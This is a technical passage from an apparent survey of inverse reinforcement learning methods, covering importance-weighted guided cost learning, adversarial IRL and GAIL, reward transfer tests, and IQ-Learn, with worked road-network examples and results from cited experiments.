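The derivation needs deterministic dynamics because the soft-optimal policy otherwise doesn't produce trajectories in proportion to their exponentiated returns. With random dynamics, the correct weight is the product of π_θ(a | s) / q(a | s) over the steps of the trajectory. Computing this weight requires the soft-optimal policy π_θ, which the program was meant to avoid computing.

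The sampling policy must also reach every trajectory with a high return. Adding the demonstrations to the samples keeps the estimate of Z from missing the trajectories that the demonstrator took. But if a neural network gives a huge reward to a trajectory that neither the demonstrator nor the sampling policy tries, the estimate leaves it out, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

Even with full coverage, a few trajectories can carry nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. As a share of the actual number, it is E[w]² / E[w²]. If log w is normal with mean m and variance v,

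E[w]² / E[w²] = exp(2m + v) / exp(2m + 2v) = exp(−v)

Suppose each step adds an independent 0.1 to the variance, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 37 per cent in the probability of an action. After 100 steps, v is 10 and the share is exp(−10), so 100,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about five. Keeping half the sample effective over 100 steps would require a variance of only 0.007 per step, or a typical mismatch of about 9 per cent. The robot tasks lasted 100 steps, and many simulated tasks last 1,000.

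### Dropping the weights

Omitting the weights and treating the sampling policy as if it were soft-optimal can make the learned behaviour vary far too much. Finn and colleagues found this when they tested the remedy on a simulated point mass with 40 demonstrations from known Gaussian distributions, although the average path was about right. When they kept the weights but removed the entropy bonus, the average path was right but the behaviour did not vary at all.

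If the current policy is π_k, the unweighted gradient for a linear reward is μ_D − μ(π_k), when it should be μ_D − μ(π_θ). Its bias is the difference in feature totals between the soft-optimal policy and the partly trained one. Suppose the weight for route 3 has already reached the right value, ln 8, but the policy has learned to take the route on only 60 per cent of trips. The correct gradient is zero, but the unweighted one is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the program wrongly raises the weight.

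A policy can also match the demonstrators' totals while the learned reward is still useless. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates reward and policy updates using fresh, unweighted samples. Its policy starts as a clone of recorded fraudsters, and its reward weights start at zero. A perfect clone would match the fraudsters' totals immediately, so the reward gradient would be zero before the system had learned any reward. The policy update keeps training from stopping there, because with no reward the entropy bonus pushes the policy towards random choices and the totals separate again. Alternating updates can stop changing the policy and reward only when the policy is soft-optimal for that reward and also matches the totals.

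### What alternating updates guarantee

The algorithm by Zeng and colleagues is a search of this kind. It runs in a single loop, improving the policy once per reward update instead of training it fully before each one. Each round computes the current policy's soft Q-values, sets the new policy's action probabilities proportional to their exponentials, and then updates the reward using one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy.

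The proof follows the policy's lag behind the moving reward. Let eₖ be the largest gap between the current policy's soft Q-values and those of the soft-optimal policy in round k. Then

eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2L ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

where L limits how much the soft Q-values can change with the reward weights. The policy improvement shrinks the old gap by the discount, and the reward update adds a new one. If each update adds at most 0.01, the gap settles below 0.01 / (1 − γ), which is 0.1 at a discount of 0.9 and 1 at a discount of 0.99. The reward must therefore change slowly compared with the policy. With a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the largest error in any action's log-probability, compared with the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, shrinks on average at a rate of 1/√K. This limits the bias in the reward updates, which leads to the guarantee for the likelihood gradient described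 earlier. Neither result says that the reward approaches the demonstrator's.

The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. The process must mix well under every policy, and the reward's gradient must be bounded as well as smooth. Even the earlier two-weight reward w₁w₂ has a gradient that grows with its weights, so the gradient is bounded only if the weights are. The theorem also assumes exact soft Q-values for the current policy. In large problems, the practical version instead estimates them with a few training steps of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and its soft Q-values with neural networks.

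With one demonstration for each of five simulated robots, and a reward that depended on states and actions, that version scored between 80 and 98 per cent of the demonstrator's return. Behavioural cloning never exceeded 13 per cent. A state-only reward learned on a four-legged robot also helped train a disabled version of the robot. The disabled robot scored 188 with the learned reward and 320 with the true reward, while the other IRL methods in the test scored between −1 and 156.

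*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to neural network rewards and proves global optimality for sufficiently wide networks. It leaves networks of ordinary, finite width as an open problem.

### Restarting at demonstrated states

A single loop reduces the computation needed for each policy update, but the learner must still discover good behaviour. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard IRL can need a number of interactions proportional to |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and T the horizon. For example, if a task works like a combination lock, with two choices at each of 50 steps and a reward only for the full combination, the learner may have to search about 10¹⁵ sequences.

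The demonstrations contain states close to success. If a simulator can place the learner one step before the end of a demonstration, the learner has only two choices to compare. It can then start two steps before the end, keep the last choice fixed, and continue backwards. Swamy and colleagues proved that the number of interactions this method needs is polynomial in the horizon.

Looking ahead also has an advantage over cloning. In one of their examples, a learner must stay in the top two of three rows, and the demonstrator always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner sometimes moves down by mistake on its second step. A clone copies the demonstrator's first move, staying in the middle, so the mistake takes it out of the safe rows. A learner that tries its later choices from the demonstrated state finds that it should move up first, because the mistake then only takes it back to the middle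 row.

However, the learner trains on states the demonstrator visited, and in use an early mistake can take it to states it has never trained on. In the worst case, its total loss over T steps grows with T² instead of T. With an average training error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the total loss could reach 1,000 under the T² bound, compared with 1 under the linear bound.

The practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes restarts at demonstrated states with ordinary starts. Each of the two bounds depends on the error on one kind of start, and FILTER's loss is at most the smaller bound. However, there is no proof that training on the mixture makes either error small. In simulation, FILTER found strong policies faster than standard IRL in four of five environments. Restarting at demonstrated states half the time worked best for walking robots, while doing so every time worked best in mazes, where exploration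 is hardest.

These guarantees cover the learner's return under any reward in the chosen class. They require the policy only to do as well as the demonstrator on average, not to be soft-optimal for each intermediate reward, so they don't establish that the final reward maximises the likelihood.

A real robot can't jump to an arbitrary state, so *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tests a substitute. A policy trained by behavioural cloning first moves the robot towards demonstrated states, and then the learner takes over. The benefit depends on how well these restarts cover the demonstrator's states. On a simulated humanoid, where cloning performed poorly, the restarts gave no observable gain.

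### Simulating the past

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) tackles a harder version of the problem, in which the learner sees only a single state rather than a trajectory. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that its owner has been avoiding it. The likelihood of the observed state is the sum of the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it. Its gradient is the MCE IRL gradient averaged over those pasts, which can be computed exactly only in small environments.

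Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns two models that run backwards. One predicts the previous action from the current state, and the other predicts the previous state from that action and the current state. The algorithm uses them to simulate several possible pasts, then runs the current policy forwards from where each past began:

gradient ≈ average feature totals of the backward runs − average feature totals of the forward runs

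If the current reward favours broken vases, the forward runs break the vase, but every backward run contains an intact one. The update then raises the reward for intact vases.

This estimate omits a correction for luck in the outcomes, which Lindner and colleagues dropped because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero. The correction is always zero if the dynamics are deterministic. If they are random, it averages to zero over all the states the process could end in, but not over the pasts leading to one particular state. For example, if an observer finds a driver at the destination, every simulated past that used the risky shortcut is one in which the road stayed dry. Without the correction, the driver looks more willing to take the shortcut than the evidence supports.

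A single state also contains too little information to train a neural network reward, which could learn to reward only that exact state. Deep RLSP instead learns features from separate simulator data and fits a reward that is linear in those features. It starts with pasts one step long and extends them to at most ten, because errors in the backward models accumulate.

The researchers compared it with a much simpler rule that rewards any state for resembling the observed one. These are average returns from three runs, given one observed state:

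| Task | Training on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah robot running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah robot running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The simple rule did better on both running tasks, probably because a snapshot of a running robot includes its speed. Simulating the past mattered more for less obvious skills. Deep RLSP learned from a single state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the robot sometimes fell over. The simple rule did not learn to do this. The researchers judged the balancing by watching videos because the skill has no score. They also found the backward models hard to train well, and consider this a possible barrier to practical use.

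### Removing the loop

All these methods interact with the environment or a simulator while they learn. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works offline from a fixed set of trajectories. It first trains a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through repeated small corrections. These corrections estimate the slope of the action's log-probability with respect to the action. Under the soft model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V doesn't depend on the action, so the corrections also estimate the slope of the soft Q-value.

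The slopes determine the soft Q-values only up to an additive constant for each state. A second stage estimates these constants, and a third computes the reward from the resulting Q-values. Chen and colleagues report training two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most settings, with rewards at least as good, on tasks that include mazes and simulated robot hands. But demonstrations cannot determine the constants when the reward can be any function of state and action, so the second stage needs further assumptions. An offline learner also can't test what behaviour its reward encourages in states missing from the recordings.

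## Turning reward inference into a classification game

Guided cost learning reweights whole trajectories, and in long tasks a few trajectories carry nearly all the weight. A classifier that compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the learner's can take over the job of the weights. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and co-workers introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The *generator* turns random noise into samples, such as images. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that sample x is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's classifications and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is

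D(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )

At the solution of the game q equals p, and D is 1/2 everywhere.

### Building the policy into the discriminator

An image generator usually can't compute the density q of its own samples, but a policy can, because it assigns every action a probability. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, used this to turn MaxEnt IRL into a GAN. The policy is the generator, and trajectories are the samples. The discriminator uses the policy's known probability q(τ) and learns only the demonstrator's part, which has the MaxEnt form:

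D(τ) = ( exp R(τ) / Z ) / ( exp R(τ) / Z + q(τ) )

Here R(τ) is the return under a learned reward, and Z is one more number to learn. For deterministic dynamics, Finn and colleagues proved three facts about this game:

1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function.
2. At that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss is the gradient of guided cost learning's sampled estimate of the MaxEnt IRL loss.
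3. The policy's objective is expected return plus entropy, minus the constant log Z.

The game is therefore the same algorithm as guided cost learning. In the three-route network, the demonstrators take route 3 on 80 per cent of trips. Suppose that the learned reward is already right but the policy takes the route on only 60 per cent. D is then 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57 for route 3. Each demonstrated trip on the route raises its reward in proportion to 1 − D, and each of the policy's trips lowers it in proportion to D:

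0.8 × 0.43 − 0.6 × 0.57 = 0

The reward stays where it is, so the built-in probability corrects for the lagging policy, as guided cost learning's weights do.

Because the policy's probabilities are known, behavioural cloning could also fit it directly by maximum likelihood. Finn and colleagues argue for the classification game when the policy is too simple to represent everything the demonstrator does. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the policy can only produce a single bell curve of steering angles. Maximum likelihood fits the curve to both groups, so the policy steers at the obstacle. A policy trained against a discriminator tends to settle on one side, so it avoids the obstacle but doesn't reproduce both behaviours.

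### Adversarial IRL

Judging whole trajectories didn't work well in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the trajectory game and found that its discriminator easily overfits. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it scored 461, while the demonstrator scored 1,538. Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), classifies single state-action pairs:

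D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

The function f is a neural network. Each round collects trajectories from the current policy, trains D to separate them from the demonstrations, and then improves the policy using the reward

log D(s, a) − log( 1 − D(s, a) ) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The two logarithms have the same denominator, which cancels. Summing the right-hand side over each trajectory and averaging over trajectories gives the expected return under f plus causal entropy, so the target of policy training is the soft-optimal policy for f.

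At the solution, the policy matches the demonstrator's policy π_D and D is 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f(s, a) = π_D(a | s), or

f(s, a) = log π_D(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The learned function is the demonstrator's soft advantage, log π_D, which behavioural cloning estimates without a classification game. It is a valid reward on the original map, but if a road the demonstrators used becomes a dead end, it still rewards a driver for turning onto that road.

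### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore gave f a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and the other two terms are potential shaping with a learned potential h. In the game, f must still equal the soft advantage, which depends on the action, but g doesn't take the action as an input. If 73 per cent of drivers turn towards village X and the rest towards village Y, g contributes the same amount to both turns, so the whole difference must come from h.

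To see what the split recovers, suppose that the true reward r depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. The soft advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting f equal to it and rearranging gives

[ g(s) − h(s) ] − [ r(s) − V(s) ] = γ [ V(s′) − h(s′) ]

The left side depends only on the current state s and the right side only on the next state, so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If the dynamics are decomposable, V − h is the same at every state, so h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant.

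Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a learned reward can give the right policy under every possible dynamics only if it is a function of the state alone. The demonstrator's actual reward may still depend on more than the state.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a reward that depends on the action and ties the potential to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence the next state. When the reward depends on the action, any potential can fit the demonstrations equally well, so choosing empowerment is an assumption that the demonstrations can't confirm.

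### Imitation without a reward

Before AIRL, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had asked why a learner that only has to imitate should infer a reward at all. They studied the policy that results from running maximum causal entropy IRL and then training on the reward it finds. If ψ is a convex penalty on the learned reward, that policy minimises

−H(π) + ψ*( d_π − d_D )

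where d_π and d_D are the visitation frequencies of the learner and the demonstrator, and ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures the mismatch between them. Inferring a reward is thus the dual of matching visitation frequencies, and the reward values are the multipliers. With no penalty the match is exact. This is useless with few demonstrations, because the policy must then avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. Restricting the reward to a bounded linear function of features gives the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng, with an entropy bonus.

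Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a penalty under which the mismatch is measured by how well a discriminator can distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The discriminator is an ordinary classifier, without the policy's probability built in, and the policy trains directly on its output. At the solution, that output is 1/2 for every state and action, so as a reward it does not favor any state or action over another. During training, it guides the policy only by indicating where the policy currently differs from the demonstrator.

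Building the policy's probability into the discriminator, as AIRL does, makes less difference here than it may seem. A converged GAIL discriminator has log-odds of zero, so adding log π gives log π_D, the same soft advantage that AIRL finds when f is not split into g and h. AIRL must split f into g and h to find a reward that could transfer.

As imitators the two methods are about equal. With 50 demonstrations per task, Fu and colleagues measured these average scores:

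| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,359 | 1,643 |
| AIRL, reward of state and action | 1,239 | 1,840 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089 | 892 |
| Demonstrator | 1,538 | 1,811 |

The state-only version did much worse on the half-cheetah, whose true reward depends partly on actions.

A learned reward can still help a learner that plans while it acts. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the policy in an adversarial method with a planner that simulates many short action sequences and scores them with the discriminator's log-odds. They trained it on four demonstrations of a simulated vehicle driving to a goal, then started the vehicle anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square. The planner reached the goal from many more starting points than a GAIL policy did. In theory this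 reward also becomes constant at convergence, so either training stopped before then or the planner's separately learned value function accounted for much of its success.

### Testing the premises

Gleave and Toyer worked out when AIRL's training steps really follow the likelihood gradient of MaxEnt IRL. For any f, the direction that improves the discriminator is

E_D[ Σₜ (1 − D) ∇f ] − E_π[ Σₜ D ∇f ]

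If D is 1/2 everywhere, this is half the difference between the two average gradients, which is the direction maximum likelihood would take. Their theorem for this result assumes that the problem has no discounting, its dynamics are deterministic, and f is already the soft advantage of some reward for which the policy is soft-optimal.

**No discounting.** The classifier's loss weights every step equally, while the discounted likelihood weights later steps less. Researchers routinely use AIRL with discounting anyway.

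**A soft advantage during training.** Nothing keeps f in this form before the game is solved. In the three-route network, suppose the policy takes the shared road on 40 per cent of trips and the demonstrators on 20 per cent. The best discriminator compares how often each state-action pair occurs, so at the fork

exp f = π_D(a | s) × 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each route

A soft advantage would give 0.5 for each, so that the two add up to one. The fork has a penalty of ln 2 because the policy goes there too often. This penalty helps imitation by pushing the policy back towards the demonstrators' states, which cloning can't do. But we can't infer what the drivers want from it, and it should vanish at the solution.

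The recovery proof for g assumes a global optimum, which AIRL is not generally guaranteed to find. In the vehicle task of Han and colleagues, the demonstrator sometimes circled near the goal instead of stopping. AIRL failed to learn both the approach and the circling, so Han and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison from distant starting points. They suspect the failure came from subtracting log π, which an earlier study had linked to unstable training.

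When the dynamics aren't deterministic, the required f may not exist in the form that AIRL uses. Suppose two roads leave a junction for the same destination. Drivers who take the first reach the destination nine times in ten, and drivers choose it 90 per cent of the time. Drivers who take the second reach it half the time, and drivers choose it 10 per cent of the time. The soft advantages of the two choices are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. But AIRL's form, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), depends only on where the driver started and arrived, so it has the same value for a successful trip on either road and can't equal both advantages.

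Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a one-sample estimate of the soft advantage in such cases. If g is the true reward and h is the soft value, the estimate is correct on average over the outcomes. But because the discriminator's loss isn't linear in f, being correct on average doesn't guarantee that this pair solves the game.

Gleave and Toyer regard their theorem as an intuition for why AIRL often works, and they say explicitly that it doesn't prove convergence. The case for using AIRL to infer rewards therefore depends heavily on experiments.

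### The first transfer tests

Fu and colleagues began with small random environments of 16 states and four actions, where they could compare the learned reward with the true one. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. When they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, but one trained on the state-action reward was barely better than random.

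In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved after training. New policies reached the goal consistently only when trained with the state-only AIRL reward. The state-action rewards encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The hardest test changed the robot's body. The researchers learned a reward from the ordinary Ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy. These are averages over five runs:

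| What the disabled Ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the trajectory game | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the trajectory game | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy from the ordinary Ant, without retraining | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. This was good evidence that the reward described running forwards and not just the old leg movements. However, the robot scored only about 41 per cent of what it scored with the true reward. On a similar task, Zeng and colleagues' maximum likelihood method later reached about 59 per cent.

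All these demonstrations came from policies that the researchers had trained on a known reward. The tests don't show whether a state-only reward can describe a person's preferences.

### Episodes that end early

Many simulated tasks stop when the robot falls over or reaches its goal. Implementations of GAIL and AIRL usually assign zero reward to everything afterwards. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that an agent can learn a task from this convention alone.

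A common choice of reward in GAIL is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. This reward is never negative, so the policy learns to prolong the episode to collect more of it. In one experiment, researchers froze an untrained discriminator at 1/2, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. They tested it on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without using any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000, which was a third of the demonstrator's score but higher than the score from behavioural cloning.

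The same reward prevents success when the aim is to finish quickly. In their example, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Half of each policy's moves are from 1 to 2, so D is 1/2 for that move. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and a quarter of the other policy's, so D is 2/3. At a discount of 0.99, the returns are

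demonstrator: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The step back earns nothing, because the demonstrator never takes it, but it lets the policy collect the first reward twice. Using log D as the reward creates the opposite problem. That reward is never positive, so a policy does best by ending the episode soon, even by falling over.

AIRL's log-odds reward can be positive or negative, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. If D is 0.1 for the policy's actions, each step gives a reward of about −2.2, so a robot that falls after ten steps totals −22, compared with −2,200 for a full episode of 1,000 steps.

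Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding an explicit state for "the episode is over" and learning its reward like any other. With this change, a simulated robot arm quickly learned from human demonstrations to reach for and push blocks. Without the change, the arm trained with the never-negative reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. The fix also improved training with an AIRL discriminator. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks that always last the same number of steps, so that the algorithms can't learn anything from the ending.

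A high imitation score on a task whose episodes can end early is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned a reward. The obvious check is to run the same algorithm with a constant reward.

### Training a fresh policy

A stricter test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from random starting weights. Guided cost learning did badly on this test in the almond-pouring task.

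In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on whether a learned reward can train a new policy from scratch. They learned rewards from simulated judges' comparisons between pairs of short recordings, so their results aren't a direct test of AIRL. But as in AIRL, a policy trains alongside the reward and supplies much of the reward's training data. On the half-cheetah task, they varied this policy's total training from one million to eight million steps, then trained 50 fresh policies for each setting. With more training, the original policy did better under the true reward, but the fresh policies did worse.

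Their explanation is that a well-trained policy supplies mostly recordings of good running, so the reward model has little data on the clumsy movements a fresh policy has to get through before it runs well. In a small two-room world, single reward networks mistakenly gave high rewards to places the original policy rarely visited, and many fresh policies went there. Averaging five networks removed the failures in that world, while the original policy's performance hardly changed.

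AIRL could suffer from the same problem, because its demonstrations contain only good behaviour, and late in training so do the policy's own trajectories. But the disabled Ant's new policy was also trained from scratch, and it learned to crawl. McKinney and colleagues also cite f-IRL, a related method that matches state frequencies, and new policies trained on its rewards reached the demonstrator's level. Whether a learned reward fails this way depends on the data and the reward model, and the only way to find out is to train a new policy on it.

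*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the test to rewards that its method had repaired using feedback. New policies trained on these rewards came close to the optimum in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the method had used during repair. The paper advises using the same number of steps, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reward to train a stronger learner.

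### Is the learning algorithm to blame?

Several groups reported that AIRL imitated poorly or that its rewards transferred badly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that these studies had used the wrong reinforcement learning algorithm with it. In their experiments, soft actor-critic improved AIRL's imitation but made its rewards worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's own trajectories, produced rewards that transferred. They therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic. On three pairs of mazes and two altered Ants, this performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with soft actor-critic did badly.

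The experiments are a fair answer to critics who had tested only the weaker combination, but the explanation is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues prove that soft actor-critic's entropy bonus adds a dynamics-dependent term to the recovered reward, but their proof assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward alone. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, as maximum causal entropy IRL assumes, the bonus belongs in both sets of equations and the extra term disappears. A simpler possible cause is that AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already includes the entropy bonus, so an algorithm that adds its own bonus counts entropy twice.

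The same paper proposes replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always satisfy this condition, because random transition matrices do with high probability. They conclude that failures to transfer come from noisy training rather than from AIRL itself.

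This argument doesn't establish transfer. The difference b between the learned and true rewards satisfies (γP − I)f = b, where f is here an unknown function of the state. The proof solves this equation only for b = 0, so it assumes that the two rewards are equal, which is what it has to show. For any discount below 1, the matrix γP − I has full rank, so some f satisfies the equation for every b.

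The checkerboard grid is a counterexample. If a robot can reach every square, P − I has rank n − 1, yet the robot's behaviour can't reveal whether white squares carry a bonus balanced by a penalty on black ones. That difference would matter if the robot could stand still. Random matrices are also a poor model of most tasks, since they let every state lead to every other in one step, while a robot can only reach nearby positions.

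### Demonstrations from several environments

Other recent work seeks to guarantee transfer through the choice of data, using demonstrators who act under different dynamics. Rolland and colleagues earlier gave exact conditions for two demonstrators whose policies are fully known. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works from recorded demonstrations instead. If at least two demonstrators share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics, the learned reward transfers to any dynamics. With one demonstrator, the paper guarantees transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

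By that result, demonstrations from a single undamaged Ant would justify trusting the learned reward on a slightly heavier Ant, but not on one with two disabled legs. AIRL can transfer a reward across larger changes using the same data only by assuming that the reward does not depend on actions.

Demonstrations in several environments take a lot of work to collect, so the choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in each available environment to get a reliable estimate of the reward. They then choose each further environment to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Their bound on the number of demonstrations covers transfer to any dynamics, and its rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, choosing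 environments this way substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed to infer a reward that transfers.

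## Learning soft values directly

Adversarial IRL trains a reward and a policy together, and each update to one changes the training objective for the other. A soft Q-function determines both. The policy is the exponential of the Q-function, normalized over actions, and the reward comes from rearranging the soft value recursion. A program can therefore fit a single Q-function to the demonstrations and then compute the reward from it, with no planning in between.

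### One reward for each soft Q-function

Fix the dynamics and the discount, and choose any table of numbers Q(s, a). The log-sum-exp over actions gives V(s), and the recursion then gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Each Q-function has exactly one reward. Each reward also has exactly one soft Q-function, because the soft value equations have a single solution when the discount is below 1. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) built a method on this correspondence. Its advantage is that finding the reward from Q only requires looking one step ahead, while finding Q from a reward requires solving a planning problem, which takes far more computation.

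In the three-route network, let Q be 0 for both roads at the fork, ln 2 for the shared road at A and ln 8 for route 3. The fork's soft value is ln 2, so the shared road has a reward of ln 2 − ln 2 = 0 and route 3 has a reward of ln 8, as in the earlier fit. Adding 1 to both Q-values at the fork leaves the policy unchanged, but changes the reward to −1 for the shared road and +1 for each road after the fork. The correspondence is between rewards and Q-functions, so a policy can still be consistent with more than one reward.

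### The IQ-Learn objective

Maximum likelihood chooses the reward that maximises the demonstrator's expected return minus the soft value of the starting state. Writing the reward in terms of Q gives

J(Q) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ r_Q(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ], where r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

After the substitution, V(s₀) is the log-sum-exp of the current Q-values at s₀, so computing it no longer requires a soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

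Garg and colleagues reach the same objective from Ho and Ermon's version of the problem, in which the reward and the policy are optimized against each other. The best policy for a given Q has a formula, so they don't need to search over policies. They then penalize the reward, most often by replacing each r_Q with φ(r_Q) = r_Q − c·r_Q², where c sets the strength of the penalty.

If φ always increases with the reward, the objective is concave in the table of Q-values. With the squared penalty, φ increases only up to a reward of 1/(2c), but Garg and colleagues prove that the solution lies in that range and is unique. The proof covers tables of Q-values, but training a neural network can still end in a poor local solution.

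At the solution, the reward compares the visitation frequencies of the learner, d_π, with those of the demonstrator, d_D:

r(s, a) = ( 1 − d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a) ) / (2c)

Suppose drivers choose once between roads A and B, and take A 80 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, any pair of rewards fits equally well if A's is ln 4 higher than B's. With c = 1/2, the rewards are about 0.15 for A and −0.60 for B, and the policy takes A on only 68 per cent of trips. As c approaches zero, the rewards approach 0.28 and −1.11 and the policy approaches 80 per cent. Of all the rewards that fit, these limiting rewards have the smallest average square over the demonstrator's choices, which is essentially the rule Belomestny and colleagues use to select a reward.

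The log-sum-exp usually has no closed form when actions are continuous, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy with soft actor-critic and uses the average of Q − log π under that policy as the soft value. Q-functions and rewards still correspond one to one for a fixed policy, as *RIZE* (2025) also explains.

### Without a penalty, the method is behavioural cloning

The soft values along any trajectory satisfy

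V(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − γ V(sₜ₊₁) )

because each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Use the demonstrations to average the right-hand side, and substitute it for V(s₀) in the objective without its penalty:

J(Q) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) ) ] = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The next state no longer appears in the objective, which is now the discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Behavioural cloning maximises this objective and requires no knowledge of the dynamics.

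This matters in practice because Garg and colleagues make the same substitution when they train offline. They found that estimating V(s₀) from the starting states alone led to overfitting. Their offline loss is therefore exactly a cloning loss plus the penalty:

−E_D[ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] + c · E_D[ ( Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a] )² ]

Only the second term of this loss provides information about the consequences of actions. When Garg and colleagues set γ to zero in a pole-balancing task with one demonstration, training became unstable and the score decayed.

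Restricting the reward avoids the reduction to behavioural cloning. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of road features, the Q-values at one junction depend on those at the next, and maximising the likelihood is the ordinary maximum causal entropy fit. Using a smaller network for Q doesn't avoid the reduction, because cloning with the same network gives the same fit.

The learner's own experience can also help, because it lets the penalty cover states that the demonstrator never visited. Garg and colleagues applied the penalty to the learner's states in their simulated robot tasks. With exact averages, adding the learner's trajectories to the sum above doesn't change its value, because the sum equals V(s₀) for any policy that starts in the same states.

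A 100-step task illustrates the benefit. The demonstrator's first action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the only demonstration reaches state 1. One action in state 2 leads back to state 1, but a policy cloned from the demonstration has no data from state 2. Cloning scored 54 out of 100, and the online version of IQ-Learn scored 100.

### SQIL: a reward of 1 or 0

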